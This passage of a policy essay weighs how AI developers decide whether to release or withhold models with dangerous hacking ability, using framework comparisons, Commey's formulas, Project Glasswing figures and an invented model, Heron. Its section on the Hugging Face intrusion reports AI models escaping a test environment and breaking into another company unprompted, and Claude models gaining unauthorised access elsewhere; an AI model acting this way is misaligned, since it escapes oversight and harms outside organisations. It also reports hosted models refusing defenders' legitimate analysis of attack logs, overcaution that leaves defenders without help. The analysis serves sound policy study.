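| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors", but only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Yes, when judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
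| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, well-resourced teams, and users backed by top-tier states | None | Yes, but its board and an independent trust must approve if this plays a major role |

Magic names one specific attacker, a talented undergraduate. Amazon uses a stricter baseline, so a rival's public model can affect whether Amazon's own model reaches the threshold.

Google uses tiers to decide how well to guard a model's weights. It expects low to medium resourced actors to gain most from help with biological and similar weapons, and thinks they are unlikely to match an OC3 group's ability to steal weights. It therefore recommends protection against dishonest insiders and well-resourced groups outside government, but not against the most capable state thieves. This reasoning is weak because whoever steals the weights may not be the one who uses them. Stolen weights could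 pass from spies to criminals, as the Coruna kit did.

Google also uses two baselines. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by comparing it with a world without generative AI. When it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may also consider other public models. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weak safeguards, Google treats the risk added by its own release as probably low. It can therefore release a model that has crossed a threshold, on the grounds that the release adds little risk.

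That is the right way to predict the effect of a single release, but it weakens the rules if every company does it. Suppose each new model adds 5 percent to the harm that attackers can do with the models already available, and every company considers 5 percent acceptable. After ten releases, the possible harm has risen by 63 percent without any company breaking its rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards in this way. Anthropic promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. This makes the cumulative increase easier to see but does not stop it.

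None of the three companies names an attacker in a cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic dropped cyber from its list of thresholds in February 2026. Two months later, it kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's own thresholds therefore did not require the best-known decision to withhold a model over hacking.

OpenAI has the opposite problem, because its detailed cyber thresholds leave out who would use the capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level. That rating commits OpenAI to stronger safeguards but doesn't show whether they most need to stop amateurs, gangs or spies. Two equally capable models can call for different release decisions if attackers can easily replace one and not the other. OpenAI may change its approach, since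 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

### Whom does withholding delay?

When a developer withholds a model, defenders need a substitute too, and a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may have to wait longer for one than a spy agency does. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares the two waits, using λ_S for sophisticated attackers (roughly the middle and top bands) and λ_D for the broad population of defenders.

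Commey shows that withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster, that is, when λ_S > λ_D. The calculation adds up the time each group can expect to have the capability and gives later time less weight, using a discount rate ρ. The total for group *i* is

*A*_i = λ_i / [ρ × (λ_i + ρ)].

A group that had the capability from the first day would get the maximum score, 1/ρ. Commey's example uses rates of 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, with ρ at 0.35. On average, attackers wait 12.6 months and score 73 percent of the maximum, while defenders wait 17.1 months and score 67 percent. At these rates, defenders would still find a substitute before attackers about 42 percent of the time.

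This result alone is not a case for release, because it leaves out amateurs. They have the fewest substitutes, so withholding delays them most of all. To include them, Commey compares the total costs and benefits of broad release and controlled access, in a simplified model where harm rises in proportion to capability. The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the less withholding achieves, and release overtakes control at the rate

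λ_S* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

Here θ is the net harm from release if sophisticated attackers had no other way to get the capability, divided by the harm they would do if they had it from the first day.

Suppose sophisticated attackers would do $100 million of harm if they had the capability from the first day. Compared with control, release would also bring $70 million in benefits, mostly from better defence, and $30 million in costs from amateurs' attacks and from being unable to recall the weights. If sophisticated attackers had no substitute, release would have a net cost of 100 + 30 − 70 = $60 million, so θ is 0.6. With ρ at 0.35, λ_S* is 0.525, so release is better if these attackers would need less than about 23 months on average to find a substitute.

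Sometimes no such threshold exists. If amateurs' attacks and the permanent costs came to $80 million instead of $30 million, θ would be 1.1, and control would be better however fast sophisticated attackers found a substitute. If the benefits exceeded all the harm, release would be better even if those attackers never found one.

If James Lewis is right that leading states already have the capability, the decision can ignore their gain. It then depends on whether defenders and other users gain more than the remaining attackers can destroy. His premise alone doesn't justify either releasing a model or withholding it.

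The third result concerns a defender-first window that lasts for a time τ. The head start is useful only if defenders have protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate μ, the chance that they finish in time is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S) × τ)).

In one of Commey's cases, μ is 0.5, λ_S is 4 and the window lasts a year. The first part of the formula is 0.5/4.5, or 0.111, and the second is 0.989. Multiplying them gives a chance of about 11 percent.

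| Defenders' average time to deploy | Attackers' average wait | Length of window | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 1 year | 11% |
| 2 years | 3 months | No end | 11% |
| 2 years | 2 years | 1 year | 32% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 43% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 1 year | 50% |

Slow defenders gain almost nothing from a longer window, because attackers catch up long before it closes, and faster deployment helps far more. The formula is somewhat optimistic, since it doesn't account for fixes that fail or for selected defenders leaking the model.

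All these inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Commey also ran a fuller model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with default safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, a defender-first window in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7 percent of combinations with narrower ranges, and in 32.3 percent with wider ones. The model can help work out which facts matter, but a company can't use it to decide what to do until somebody measures them.

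### Project Glasswing and later releases

Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The programme gives a rough idea of how fast defenders can turn access into protection. Aspen Digital, part of the US think tank the Aspen Institute, summarises Anthropic's figures up to 22 May for more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
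| Possible flaws that the model found | 23,019 |
| Serious flaws that people confirmed | 1,587 |
| Serious flaws reported to the projects' maintainers | About 530 |
| Flaws fixed | 75 |

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Most of the delay came from checking flaws, writing fixes and getting people to install them, and finding flaws was no longer the hard part.

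These figures give a very rough estimate of μ. If all 1,587 serious flaws had been waiting since the announcement about six weeks earlier, 75 fixes would put μ at about 0.4 a year, close to the 0.5 in Commey's example. This is too low because Anthropic had found many of the flaws more recently and had not yet reported most of them. Counting only the flaws it had reported gives about 1.3 a year. But this still treats a flaw as fixed once a maintainer has written the fix, even if users have not installed it.

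The open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos's results at exploiting flaws in August, four months after the announcement. If attackers waited four months on average for a substitute, λ was 3, and between 12 and 30 percent of the flaws would be fixed in time even if Anthropic never released its model. The true share could lie outside this range, because some attackers may have found a substitute sooner and maintainers may have become faster after May.

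The figures also leave out the participating companies, which found more than 10,000 flaws in their own software. A large company can assign its own programmers to fix flaws, while a volunteer maintainer often has nobody to ask for help, so Glasswing may have protected its corporate members much better than the open-source projects. It also helps to choose defenders with a wide reach, as the PHP Foundation did when it started with big web hosts.

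Attackers can also study a fix to find the flaw, then exploit it before defenders install the fix. Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers exploit flaws, on average, less than a day after disclosure. The median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 to 43 days. The first figure covers only flaws that somebody exploits, but most defenders fix those flaws after attacks have begun.

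Later releases have kept the same order, with defenders or government testers first and the public afterwards. OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 models in June until US government testers had cleared them. In October, Google gave vetted defenders Gemini 4 Argon without the usual restrictions on hacking, through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Developers, businesses and consumers were to get the model later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

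Commey proposes ending such a window when milestones are met, such as tested fixes, a list of protected systems, and help for organisations that could not otherwise install the fixes. A fixed date is a poor way to end it, because the date can arrive before anybody is safer.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and spent about two and a half days inside its systems. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

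Hugging Face's staff then had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

The refusals show that filters on hosted models can stop defenders as well as the attackers they are meant for. Hugging Face was a capable organisation and quickly found a substitute, GLM-5.2. A small hospital might have had neither the staff nor the hardware to run it.

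The case is weaker evidence for publishing the *newest* models. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models but still good enough for the analysis, so Hugging Face needed only a capable model that it could control. Commey also points out that nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse such requests, and that publishing the weights of OpenAI's models would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

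The intrusion also shows that keeping a model inside a company does not remove all the risk. Anterola and colleagues estimate that internal use adds almost no harm, but their exposure estimates cover people who misuse a model. At OpenAI, the models themselves caused the damage during a safety test. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases, going back to April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

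Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted, self-hosted model ready for emergencies. As an alternative, Commey suggests that providers unlock their models for identified emergency responders, log everything the responders do and review it afterwards. Google gives vetted defenders unrestricted access, which solves much the same problem, but only for organisations that joined before they were attacked.

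### Which danger should come first?

One position is that developers should guard first against the large number of low-tier users. Withholding a model and checking users' identities both hinder amateurs more than spies. Even safeguards that an expert can remove may deter casual users. In Commey's illustrative figures, default safeguards stop 62 percent of casual misuse and reduce defenders' benefit by 13 percent. All else equal, these safeguards are worth having unless the defensive benefit is nearly five times as large as the casual misuse.

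The best reply is that these users often don't need the newest model. Small, older models are enough for much fraud, and estimates by Anterola and colleagues suggest that once a slightly weaker model is public, a newer one mainly adds to the middle band's harm. Strict controls on a new model may therefore hinder defenders every day while barely affecting most fraud. This reply is much weaker for hacking, where small models still do badly and AI agents increasingly supply the skill attackers lack.

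Other people would guard first against rare catastrophes, even if that allowed more ordinary crime. A company can tighten filters after a rise in fraud, but it can't recall published weights after somebody uses them to start an epidemic. Anthropic largely takes this view. Its policy covers only the most severe harms, and one of its thresholds concerns weapons that could be at least as deadly as COVID-19. California and New York law sets a much lower threshold, requiring companies to reduce risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A repeat of WannaCry would be close to that threshold.

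The difficulty is that the probabilities are guesses, and almost any restriction looks justified with a high guess and excessive with a low one.

A better approach is to look for attackers who lack only one thing. Anthropic does this in its threshold for new biological weapons, which a model meets if it could replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic estimates that only hundreds of such specialists exist. Researchers could test a model for this ability more directly than they can estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic, although tests with novices would not detect it.

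A third group wants to give defenders access as early as possible. OpenAI argues that we are in a "defender's window", when AI can give defenders an advantage before the same abilities become widely available to attackers. Aspen Digital adds that defenders have more people, more computing power and legitimate access to their own systems. It wants the US government to put less effort into restricting models and more into getting them to hospitals, water companies and other critical services.

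The best reply to this argument comes from Project Glasswing, where early access turned up thousands of possible flaws but led to only 75 fixes in open-source projects in the first six weeks. Aspen Digital accepts much of this and says that handing out models without people to check the results "delivers noise without signal". OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells AI to defenders.

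A company deciding whether to release a powerful new model should first consider the danger of a catastrophe, because causing one is the only mistake it cannot correct after publishing the weights. If release would add little to that danger, defenders' progress is the best guide to when to release the model. The number of low-tier users matters most for deciding which safeguards to keep when the model becomes public.

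### A review of one imagined model

Suppose a company has built a model, Heron, that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in office routers and firewalls. Selected defenders already have it under trusted access. The company can publish the weights today, publish them in six months, or keep them private for the year. All the numbers below are invented.

The review begins with the attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends threat scenarios that specify who the attacker is, which flaws and techniques they use, and how much damage they could do. For Heron, the company considers amateurs who break into small offices, an amateur who builds a worm, ransomware crews who attack larger firms, and state agencies that want a hidden way into networks.

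Next, the company estimates how long each group would wait for a substitute, how many extra break-ins each attacker would manage, and how much damage each break-in would do. The uplift formula gives an attacker's gain at one moment, so the company averages it over a year. Release today gives a group (1 − e^(−λ)) / λ of what a full year's access would be worth, and release after six months gives it (e^(−λ/2) − e^(−λ)) / λ.

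| Who uses Heron | Average wait for a substitute | Harm with a full year's access | Added by release today | Added by release in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low band | 6 months | 20,000 attackers × 0.05 break-ins × $20,000 = $20 million | $8.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Middle band | 4 months | 200 crews × 3 break-ins × $500,000 = $300 million | $95 million | $17.3 million |
| Top band | 2 months | 10 agencies × 20 break-ins × $1 million = $200 million | $33.3 million | $1.6 million |
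| One amateur with a worm | 6 months | 0.2% chance × $10 billion = $20 million | $8.6 million | $2.3 million |
| Total | | $540 million | $146 million | $24 million |

The company then counts what defenders gain. The selected defenders have Heron under all three options, so the choice affects only the other defenders. Suppose a full year's access would let these others prevent $100 million of damage, and they would wait a year on average for a substitute. Releasing Heron today would then prevent $63 million, and releasing it in six months would prevent $24 million.

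Releasing the weights today is the worst option, because it adds $82 million more harm than it prevents. Releasing them in six months comes out almost even with keeping them private, before counting what the selected defenders fix in the meantime. If their fixes stop a third of the extra break-ins and worms, the later release adds only about $16 million of harm and comes out about $8 million ahead of keeping the weights private. The company can keep Heron under trusted access for now and decide in six months, when it knows how many routers have the fixes.

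Before then, the company should check the figures that could change the result. The most important is the number of extra break-ins a ransomware crew would manage. If that number is one instead of three, the later release is ahead by about $12 million even without the fixes, though release today still loses by $19 million. The company would therefore learn more from testing Heron with experienced hackers than from another trial with novices.

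The company should include the risk of a catastrophe in the total and also report it separately. Release today adds about a 1 in 1,200 chance that an amateur's worm does $10 billion of damage, compared with about 1 in 4,300 for release in six months. A company that refused to add more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of such damage would reject immediate release even if defenders gained enough to outweigh the average harm.

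Heron's profits should not count in this decision. Commey notes that a company can earn money from controlled access whether or not the controls protect anybody, and that another company may publish weights to win customers while the public suffers the harm from misuse.

Finally, the company writes down what would reopen the decision. Commey suggests four triggers: new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing the safeguards, and failure to deliver promised fixes. If a rival published an equally good model next month, withholding Heron would no longer protect anyone, and the only question left would be whether some defenders could use Heron but not the rival's model. A fall in running costs could let many more amateurs use Heron, which would count against publishing it. The case for publishing would also weaken if few routers had the fixes after six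 months, but waiting longer would help little unless the company also paid people to write and install them.
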